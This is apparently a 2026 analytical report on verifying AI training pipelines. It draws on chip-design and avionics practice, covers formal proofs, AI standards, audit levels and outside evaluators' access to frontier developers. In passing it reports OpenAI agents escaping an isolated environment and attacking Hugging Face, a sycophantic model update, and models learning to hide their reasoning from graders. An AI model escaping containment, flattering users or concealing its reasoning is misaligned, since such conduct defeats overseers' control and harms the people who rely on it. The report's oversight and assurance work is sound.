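Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the spoilers are armed, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the wheels are spinning, and tests 3 and 4 only in the weight. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough, and test 1 would expose the mistyped "and". Engineers derive the tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards. Writing tests just to reach uncovered lines would raise coverage without showing whether those lines do what they should.

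For the most critical software, someone other than the author must meet 30 of the 71 objectives, including many of the reviews. This is meant to catch misunderstandings that authors would repeat when checking their own work.

A team that relies on a tool's output without checking it must also qualify the tool, which means gathering evidence that it can be trusted for that use. DO-330 describes how to do this at five levels of strictness. A program that writes critical flight code falls under the strictest level because it could insert an error, while a test program that can only miss errors usually falls under the least strict. Plumbline would resemble the test program, and a coding agent that writes training software would resemble the program that writes flight code. Teams could collect similar evidence for an AI checker by planting known bugs, as Gwardys did with torchtest2. Such evidence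 is harder to collect for an agent whose output varies from run to run, so it makes more sense to check everything the agent produces.

Checking software against its requirements does not help if a requirement is wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The software met its requirements, but they let it act repeatedly on the reading of a single sensor. In the terms used for AI pipelines, the software passed verification but failed validation. Faulty readings led to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

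### From seL4 to 123 libraries

For a long time, few teams could afford to prove ordinary software correct. The best-known software with such a proof is seL4, a small operating system core whose developers proved that its code matches a complete mathematical specification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

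AI has greatly reduced this effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 900 times that of the seL4 proof.

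The proofs establish much less about each library than the seL4 proof does about its kernel. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed random inputs to a library to find crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The result holds for single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't cover functions that the test programs never call.

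A library that turned every picture upside down could satisfy this property, and so could a data loader that left out the token marking the end of a reply. Proofs of this kind would have missed the 32 silent problems that Plumbline found in training software, because none of them caused a crash.

The proofs are still far more thorough than the fuzz tests they replace. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a fault in an image decoder that appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Random testing is unlikely to trigger it. Claude repaired some of the libraries before proving them, so those proofs apply to the repaired code.

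Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that a team working with Gemini agents proved that the Signal messaging app's compiled encryption code matches a specification. This is a stronger result than proving only that the code won't crash, because it also covers what the code computes. Encryption suits this approach because its inventors already define it mathematically.

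Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models' mistakes hardly matter for proofs, because a small checking program rejects invalid proofs. The checker could have bugs too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the core of the Lean checker in several languages, so each version can check the others. The software around a proved program is a weaker point. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a proved compression program with random inputs and found a bug in the Lean runtime, which the program depended on. Will Wilson, who heads Antithesis, a company that sells testing as an alternative to proof, told Inc. Russia that his company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found further faults in the verified code.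 His account is consistent with the Lean case.

Proofs also need maintenance. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) returned to code he had proved correct seven years earlier and found that the latest version of the proving tool could no longer complete the proof. The code was still correct, but repairing the proof by hand would have taken several days, so he gave the job to an AI agent. Training frameworks change far more often than his code did.

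As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work lies in writing the specification. An experiment on finding logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule about what it should do, gives some idea of what a specification is worth. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes why such bugs rarely trigger automated tools. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports the results for Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known bugs:

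| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when researchers also supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |

Some newer Claude models could recall many of the older bugs, which may have inflated the scores. Recall is less likely to explain why supplying the rule raised scores, since the same model was tested with and without it. But the researchers took these rules from bugs they already knew about, and a team checking new code has to work out the right rules itself.

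AI can draft specifications too, but someone has to check them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof applies only to its own model of the code and its own specification. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who both worked on seL4, warn in Inc. Russia that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program. Tolmach, Klaus, Andronick and Klein all sell verification services, but their warning follows from how proofs work, since a proof doesn't cover a requirement that its specification omits.

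### The three fields compared

| | Chip design | Aircraft software | Large AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Design documents, instruction sets and layout rules | Requirements linked to code and tests | Exact for most training steps, partial for rewards, missing for "harmless" |
| Reference | Separate model of the design | Expected results derived from the requirements | Published or simplified code for one step; none for the finished weights |
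| Repeatability | Simulations repeat exactly from the same random seed | Tests are usually repeatable | Possible at some cost, often only on the same set-up |
| Coverage measure | Listed situations, lines of the design, proved properties | Requirements, statements, decisions and conditions | Layers and settings for code; no accepted measure for behaviour |
| Cost of a late fault | Months of delay and up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Deaths and grounded fleets | Lost computation and harm to users; developers can often restore an older version |
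| Independence of testers | Usually a separate team in the same company | Compulsory for many objectives on critical software | Mostly the developer's choice, with some outside evaluators |
| Release decision | Company signs off against agreed criteria | Aviation authority approves the aircraft | Developer decides, partly by judgement |

AI developers are closest to chip designers and safety-critical software developers in their training code, and furthest from them in judging what the trained model does. Making training repeatable is less of an obstacle than it seems, because ordinary determinism can add as little as 2% to training time.

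### Does costly failure explain the discipline?

People often attribute chip designers' care to the cost of mistakes. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to rare divisions because five entries were missing from a lookup table. Intel estimated that the fault would affect one random division in 9 billion, but replacing the chips cost it $475 million. The company then invested heavily in proving its arithmetic circuits correct.

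If cost were the whole explanation, developers would check large training runs just as carefully. Suppose a fault has probability p and would cost L, and a check has a chance r of catching it in time. The check is then worth up to

$$p\,r\,L$$

A lost week of Olmo 3's training would cost about $344,000. If a fault that loses a week has a 10% chance of occurring and a check catches 80% of such faults, the check is worth up to $27,500, or $2.75 million for a run of the same length that costs 100 times as much. With the same probabilities, a check on a chip whose respin costs $20 million is worth $1.6 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so the largest training runs have for years cost about as much as chip projects.

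The fields differ partly because AI developers can undo more of their mistakes. They can return to a checkpoint during training, and OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o after the sycophantic update, whereas a chipmaker has to wait months for a new version of a chip. Training faults are also easier to overlook. Engineers can catch a chip's division error by comparing its output with the known answer, but developers may never notice that a fault made their model slightly worse, because they have no correct result to compare it with.

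High costs don't guarantee success either, given the 5% figure and the chipmakers that budget for respins. Companies tend to check until another month of work costs more than the faults it would prevent, counting only the losses they expect to bear themselves. When an aircraft crashes or a chatbot encourages a dangerous decision, other people bear much of the harm. In aviation, the law forces companies to take that harm into account. AI developers therefore have a strong financial reason to check code and hardware, where a fault wastes their own money, and a weaker one to look for harmful behaviour.

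### What transfers at each stage

Traceability carries over to training data almost unchanged, as provenance records. Schemas and hashes also have exact rules. But nobody can specify "useful text" or "harmful biology" exactly, so filters for them still depend on human labels and estimates from samples.

Nearly every chip method suits the training code. Developers already use references, assertions and equivalence proofs. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship* reports that Theorem's verification method found a bug that testing at Anthropic had missed. Developers could make more use of coverage targets. Plumbline changes one setting at a time, which takes 11 runs for a standard recipe and 10 on-off settings but never tests two of them switched on together. Testers of ordinary software can cover every combination of every pair of settings in six runs. If a run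 fails, the team has to find out which settings caused it, but six one-step tests take little time. It would also help to have a named person sign off on the code before a long run and record every exception.

During a training run, assertions on copied weights and checks on arithmetic have exact rules, so developers can test them by planting faults. Chip and car engineers routinely do this to see whether a safety mechanism responds. The loss has no specification, so developers can only compare it with a prediction from earlier runs.

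Information-flow checks transfer well to reinforcement learning, and so does the aviation rule that someone other than the author reviews critical work. Both are good at catching faults like Anthropic's error with the chains of thought. It is harder to establish whether the grader rewards the right thing. A few lines can completely define success for sorting a list, but tests only partly define it for repairing a program, and nobody has an exact definition of a kind or honest reply.

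A table linking each intended behaviour to a test would have shown that OpenAI's release process in April 2025 had no test for sycophancy. Thresholds set in advance and independent testers also transfer to model evaluations, but structural coverage does not. In aircraft code, a branch that no test runs may hide an untested requirement. In a model without separate experts, a single prompt uses almost every weight, so the first test would reach nearly full coverage without showing how the model would handle the next prompt. Counting the kinds of request tested is more informative, but nobody has a complete list of them.

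The proof methods used in chip design and safety-critical software can be applied to a trained network only when the property to be proved can be stated in numbers. They can prove properties of the advice a small collision-avoidance network gives, but not that a chatbot is harmless.

Export and serving are again close to chip design, because the served model should compute the same function as the tested one. Equivalence checks apply directly, with a tolerance for rounding, and teams should repeat them after every change to the compiler or hardware. Checks that rely on attestation also depend on the chips. Help Net Security reports that the search for logic bugs found a flaw in the update process of Caliptra, a component meant to guarantee which software a chip runs. The flaw could have allowed unverified firmware to run.

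## What standards and certificates could rest on

An airline doesn't inspect the flight software of an aircraft it buys, because an aviation authority has already certified the aircraft. Buyers of AI models have no equivalent. A certificate may cover the company's process, a tool, a training run or the finished model, and each supports different conclusions:

| Subject of the certificate | Evidence it needs | What a buyer or regulator may infer | What does not follow |
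|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation's process | Policies, records, interviews, a sample of projects | The company has a procedure and followed it in the cases examined | That any particular model was trained correctly |
| A tool | Results on planted faults and known answers, with exact versions | The tool is reliable for the stated use | That the team used it on the right files |
| A training run | Logs, hashes, repeated steps, comparisons with a reference | The run matched its specification in the respects tested | That the specification was right |
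| A finished model | Test results, details of the harness, an argument that the tests resemble real use | The model met stated thresholds under stated conditions | That it behaves well in other conditions |

### Certifying how a company manages AI

The main international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023. A company that follows it sets a policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, keeps records and corrects failures. An outside certifier checks that the company does these things. The standard does not set a maximum miss rate for data filters or an error tolerance for gradient calculations.

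In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers. It adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because the market is new. Better auditors make certificates more comparable, but they still examine the company's management system.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a 42001 certificate, but its reward code still gained access to chains of thought in later training. This doesn't mean that the certifier did poor work, since a management audit doesn't require anyone to open each environment's reward code. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* makes the same distinction between having a governance process and showing that a particular system behaves as its maker claims. The distinction holds even though BABL AI sells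 audits.

### Standards for testing

The ISO/IEC 42119 series is closer to the technical work. Part 2, published in November 2025 (ISO, 2025), applies an older series on software testing to AI. Teams identify a system's risks and choose tests to match. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2*, the resulting test records can support audits and safety cases. A team would have to look for a test for "the grader may see the reasoning" only if it had identified that as a risk.

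Later parts of the series are more specific. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the certification company SGS, listed Part 3 as a draft in January 2026. Part 3 covers verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. Part 7 will cover red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* describes a proposed Part 8 on judging the quality of systems that answer text with text.

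In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works mainly on how to measure AI systems. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a service that opened in July 2026 and tests voluntarily submitted models on data their developers have never seen. Using unseen data addresses the problem of contaminated test questions more directly than searching a training corpus. But the first three tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so a good result is weak evidence of how well a chatbot performs.

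An earlier NIST pilot looked at applications in use. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe how assessors labelled testers' conversations and combined the labels with questionnaires, and examine whether the resulting scores measured what they were supposed to. Both programmes produce evidence about a model or application, but neither issues a safety certificate.

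### The European rules in December 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, some standards have legal force. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, reviews the result and, if it approves, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows such a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement unless evidence shows otherwise.

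In May 2023, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or law enforcement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed only one harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to July and its legal effect to 14 October.

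According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), following EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. That article requires written procedures for testing before, during and after development, but lets the company choose the tests. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything" is therefore too strong. CEN-CENELEC's separate standard on risk management, *prEN 18228* (2026), is still a draft. It went to national members for comment in May, and following a draft gives no presumption of conformity.

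The missing standards were one reason for postponing the rules themselves. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The main dates are now:

| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
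| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

Large language models fall under the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not requested any standards for such models by October 2026. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. Following the code helps a company show that it complies, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity.

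The code's safety chapter applies to models that could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each training token, which puts the larger Olmo 3 at

$$6\times(32\times10^{9})\times(6\times10^{12})\approx1.2\times10^{24}$$

or about an eighth of the threshold. Developers above it who sign the code agree to evaluate their models for severe risks, report the results to the EU's AI Office and usually involve outside evaluators.

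*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital department (DG CNECT), interprets signatories' commitment to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. People in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Redwood Research suspected that nobody at Anthropic was responsible for checking all the reward code. A named owner would address that problem, but would still need a test for the code.

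| Document | Status | Technical checks or documented management? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | Published | Management, and the competence of its auditors |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published | Technical tests, which the team chooses according to risk |
| EN 18286 | Harmonised | Management, including written test procedures |
| prEN 18228 | Draft | Mainly a process for managing risk |
| Safety chapter of the EU code | In use, voluntary | Tests of the model, plus management |
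| NIST's evaluation service | In use, voluntary | Tests of the model on hidden data |

A developer could satisfy all of these without comparing one training gradient with an independent reference, so assurance about the pipeline has to come from other sources. The car industry has a useful method for deciding which tools need the most scrutiny.

### How much confidence a tool needs

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars, rates each development tool on two questions. Could an error in the tool put a fault into the product or hide one? If so, how likely is the team to prevent or detect that error? The answers determine a tool confidence level, or TCL:

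| Could a tool error matter? | Chance of preventing or detecting it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

At TCL1 the team can use the tool without qualifying it. At the other levels the team has to collect evidence, such as a record of successful use, a review of how the maker developed the tool, or tests of the tool itself. The more dangerous a failure of the car could be, the more the standard favours testing the tool or building it to a safety standard over relying on its record of use.

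The rating depends as much on the process around the tool as on the tool itself. A compiler full of bugs could be rated TCL1 if the team reliably checks everything it produces.

An evaluation harness can hide a fault, because a scoring error may make a dangerous model look safe. A team that runs one harness and trusts the result is unlikely to detect such an error, so the harness belongs at TCL3. Running the harness first on an older model with a known score would expose many scoring errors. It would miss one that affects only the new model, such as discarding a kind of reasoning that the older model didn't produce, so TCL2 seems right. To justify TCL1, the team could score the same attempts with a second, separately written harness and investigate every disagreement.

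The team could qualify the harness by feeding it recorded attempts that contain known failures. If it flags all of 60 varied failures, the 3/n rule puts its miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. That result covers only failures like the ones tested, so a team would need new evidence before using a harness qualified for multiple-choice questions on agents.

A training framework can put a fault directly into the weights. A team that watches only the loss should assume a low chance of detection, because at least 16 of the 32 silent problems Amazon found were in runs that passed their convergence checks. That low chance puts the framework at TCL3. Comparing gradients with an outside reference and checking copied weights during the run could bring it to TCL2. TCL1 would be hard to defend for a new architecture, because there may be no reference for its layers.

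A long record of use is weak evidence that a training framework is reliable, because a new model often relies on code that few people have run. The evidence also has to include the version of every library the framework depends on, and if one changes, the team should repeat the affected tests. ISO 26262 relies on agreed grades of danger for a car's functions, but AI developers have no agreed grades for what a model might do.

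### From evidence to an argument

Qualified tools produce evidence, but someone still has to explain why the evidence supports a claim. An assurance case sets out that explanation as a main claim, the smaller claims it depends on, the evidence for each, and the assumptions. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim concerns safety.

Take the claim that no chain of thought reached the reward during a training run. It depends on four smaller claims:

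- the list of environments is complete;
- the code tested is the code that ran;
- the sample includes episodes in which a leak would occur;
- the test would recognise the leak.

If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of an argument's four parts, and the parts could fail independently, they should be only about 81% confident in the whole argument (0.95⁴). Writing the argument out also shows where more work would help. For example, running a hundred times as many test episodes would not help if the list of test environments left one out.

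The depth of an audit determines which assumptions it can check. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led a proposal for four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe them as follows:

| Level | Typical audit | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system, mainly through its public interface | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
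| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with samples of logs, internal documents and interviews | Careless practice and selective reporting of results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, and large undisclosed runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception by a determined company | Very little, if the methods work |

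Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for leading models and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year and AAL-3 possibly in early 2027. The AAL-3 date looks optimistic because that level depends partly on cryptographic records of training, which researchers have so far demonstrated mostly on small models.

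The levels are useful mainly because they make auditors state what they did not check. "We found no dangerous ability in three weeks" and "the company could not have hidden a large training run" are very different findings, yet a company could call either one a successful audit in a press release. The levels describe an audit's depth, so an AAL-3 audit could still find that a company's safety practices are terrible.

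### A certificate for one narrow claim

A certificate for chains of thought is a good place to start because an assessor can test it without defining good behaviour. The draft below assumes a developer with 3,000 environments and an assessor working at about AAL-2. Its numbers are proposals that no standards body has adopted.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Claim | In training run R, no program or model that calculated a reward received the chain of thought, whether in full, in part or as a summary |
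| Scope | Every reinforcement learning episode between two checkpoints, which the certificate identifies by hash |
| Outside the scope | Earlier training, pressure on reasoning through the answers, and whether the reasoning is honest |
| Automated test | Insert a random string into the reasoning of recorded episodes and search for it in the grader's inputs; where rewards are deterministic, also change the reasoning and compare the rewards |
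| Sample for that test | 300 episodes from each environment, spread over the start, middle and end of the run: 900,000 in total |
| Reading | One recorded grader input from each environment: 3,000 in total |
| Check on the test | A separate person plants 60 leaks of different kinds in copies of the environments; the assessor must find all of them |
| Passing result | No leak found, with every unexplained difference in reward investigated |
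| Independence | The assessor did not write the reward code, does not report to anyone who did, and chooses the episodes after the developer has fixed the records by publishing their hash |
| Expiry | 12 months |
| Events that void it | More reinforcement learning on the weights; an unlisted environment; records that do not match their hash; a newly discovered kind of leak that the tests could not have found |

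The claim concerns what the grader received, not whether the reasoning influenced the score, which would be much harder to test.

If a leak affects 1% of an environment's episodes, a sample of 300 episodes has a 95% chance of including it. The results on the 60 planted leaks are consistent with a test that misses up to 5% of leak types. Multiplying the 95% chance of sampling the leak by a 95% chance of recognizing it gives a detection chance of about 90%, which the certificate should state. The certificate should also state that the automated test would probably miss a leak that affects only one in 10,000 of an environment's episodes.

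The work is affordable. If each automated test takes 10 seconds, all 900,000 take 2,500 processor-hours. That costs about $5,000 at $2 an hour, the approximate rate implied by Olmo 3's reported cost. Reading 3,000 inputs for two minutes each takes 100 hours. Building the test for 3,000 different environments would probably cost more than running it, unless the environments share most of their reward code.

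The assessor also has to confirm that the list of environments is complete. One way is to compare the number of episodes in the training program's own logs with the total for all listed environments, which catches a forgotten environment. A developer who falsified both sets of records could still pass, so the certificate belongs at AAL-2.

A company could use its own staff as assessors for internal decisions. For a certificate that outsiders rely on, the assessor should come from another organisation and disclose who paid for the assessment. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California passed a law in September setting standards for such organisations, and that the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries about evaluators who depend on contracts with the companies they assess. Outside checks also can't replace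 the developer's own, as the industry's Frontier Model Forum (2025) says of third-party assessments in general. An assessor who arrives after training can report a leak but can't undo it, so the developer should run the automated test before training starts.

The claim has an expiry date, even though the run has already finished, because people may learn of new ways for reasoning to leak. After a year, somebody should consider whether the old tests would have caught them.

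A buyer who sees this certificate may infer that graders probably did not teach the model to hide its reasoning by scoring that reasoning directly. A regulator could accept it as evidence for one step of a safety case that relies on reading chains of thought. The certificate does not show that the model's reasoning reveals its real intentions, because a model can learn to conceal them in other ways.

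### Whether it is too early for standards

Standards may be out of date by the time they are written. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The average European standard takes about six years to write, and Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal to reduce this to four. When the Commission requested its AI standards in 2023, no major developer had released a model that writes long chains of thought before it answers, so anyone writing a standard then would have had no reason to require that such reasoning be kept from graders.

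Standardising the parts that change slowly would help. The headings of the draft certificate could stay the same for years while a technical group updates the list of planted leaks every few months. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them fails. The Commission's proposal would let companies use some intermediate results to show conformity before a standard is finished, though Parliament and the Council still have to consider it.

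Taylor, who runs an AI company and once worked on standards at NIST, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that rapid progress is a reason to build public, standardised testing tools now. His argument is stronger for checks with an exact right answer, such as whether two files match, than for tests of behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings tested. A fixed pass mark for "safe behaviour" could therefore give false confidence for as long as the standard lasted.

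Companies may also treat a standard as paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the dangers that caused the fire. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments of AI could do more to protect companies than people.

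Planted faults are a partial defence, because an assessor either finds them or doesn't, however good the documents look. But companies may start to look only for the kinds of fault that assessors usually plant, so someone outside the company should choose new faults each time.

The third objection is that standards favour large companies, which can afford to help write them and to comply. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that company experts outnumbered independent ones in European work on AI standards. Outsiders have trouble checking the current balance. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, describes a complaint that the responsible committee's agendas, minutes and membership are not public. The Ombudsman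 was still pressing for more openness in late November (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The European Commission told the inquiry that it reviews each harmonised standard before citing it. That review can catch a text that falls short of the law, but it is less likely to reveal a stricter test that the committee considered and dropped. Publishing the minutes would help reveal such tests.

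Costs also fall more heavily on smaller developers. A fixed audit fee of $500,000 would add 18% to the cost of training Olmo 3, but only 0.5% to the cost of a $100 million run. The EU code partly avoids this by applying its safety chapter only to the most capable models. For smaller developers, free public tests would help more than an exemption, because their customers also want to know that a model was trained correctly.

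## Limits for the oversight of frontier developers

If every verification tool worked perfectly and a leading developer used them all, a regulator could learn which data and code produced a model, whether the training program computed what its programmers intended, and whether customers are using the model that the developer tested. An auditor could confirm this without relying on the developer's word. A government that had signed a treaty on AI training could confirm that another country's training run took place as declared.

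Even with these tools, overseers would not know whether the developer had trained for the right behaviour, how the model acts in situations nobody tested, what staff did with it before release, or whether the developer had trained another model in secret. They would also need the developer's permission, or a law, to get access.

### Who gets in and who controls publication

Most outside access to leading developers depends on voluntary agreements. The most extensive one so far gives six staff of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, office space and company hardware at Anthropic. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

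Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. The company says it generally tries to share such details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. Until it does, METR can't compare gradients with an independent reference, because that requires knowing what the layers compute. The arrangement is better suited to studying a model's behaviour and the company's practices than to finding faults in the training code.

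OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, whose terms thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the insides of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The terms of the other two appear below with two of Anthropic's:

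| Evaluator | What it can examine | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what the company's risk assessors see | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
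| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests of the models' alignment and their results, for six weeks | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Critics object most to the limits on whom the evaluators can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem able to interview staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

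An overseer who finds no faults in a sample of training episodes can put an upper limit on the share of faulty episodes only if the sample is random. If the developer chooses the sample, any number of the other episodes could be faulty. The same is true of interviews and documents, so the overseer's right to choose what to examine matters more than the amount of material the developer provides.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiner. METR takes no payment for this work, which removes one pressure, but it accepts free access and computing credit from the companies and needs their goodwill to be invited back.

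The later agreements improve on earlier terms in one respect, by letting METR and Apollo tell readers that something is missing and how it affects their conclusions. During a three-week pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research wrote a 61-page internal report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. They couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

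### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's models

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR published its review of that section on 20 October.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

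An outsider with good access could judge whether the models are currently dangerous without establishing that they have the aims Anthropic wanted. An argument that models are safe because their capabilities are limited also weakens with each stronger model, even if nothing else changes.

In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI-automated research was very low. A reviewer can reach such a finding and still agree with the claim. This kind of review is more useful than a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" because it identifies which part of the argument needs more evidence.

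### What redaction removed

On 5 November, METR published its second large study at Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The study ran from August to October under an older agreement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's description of what it saw: scores of unreleased models, records of computing use, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff.

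METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

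Readers can see an estimate based on benchmark scores, which puts the speed-up at 1.9 times with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and can argue about whether those benchmarks measure the right thing. They can't assess the reasoning behind METR's finding that no major bottleneck is likely to slow progress in the next 12 months, because Anthropic redacted that analysis. This finding matters most for forecasting, but METR had little confidence in it and had changed its mind several times as it saw more data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own view that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

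Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing a method that doubles the pace of research would spread the acceleration that worries METR.

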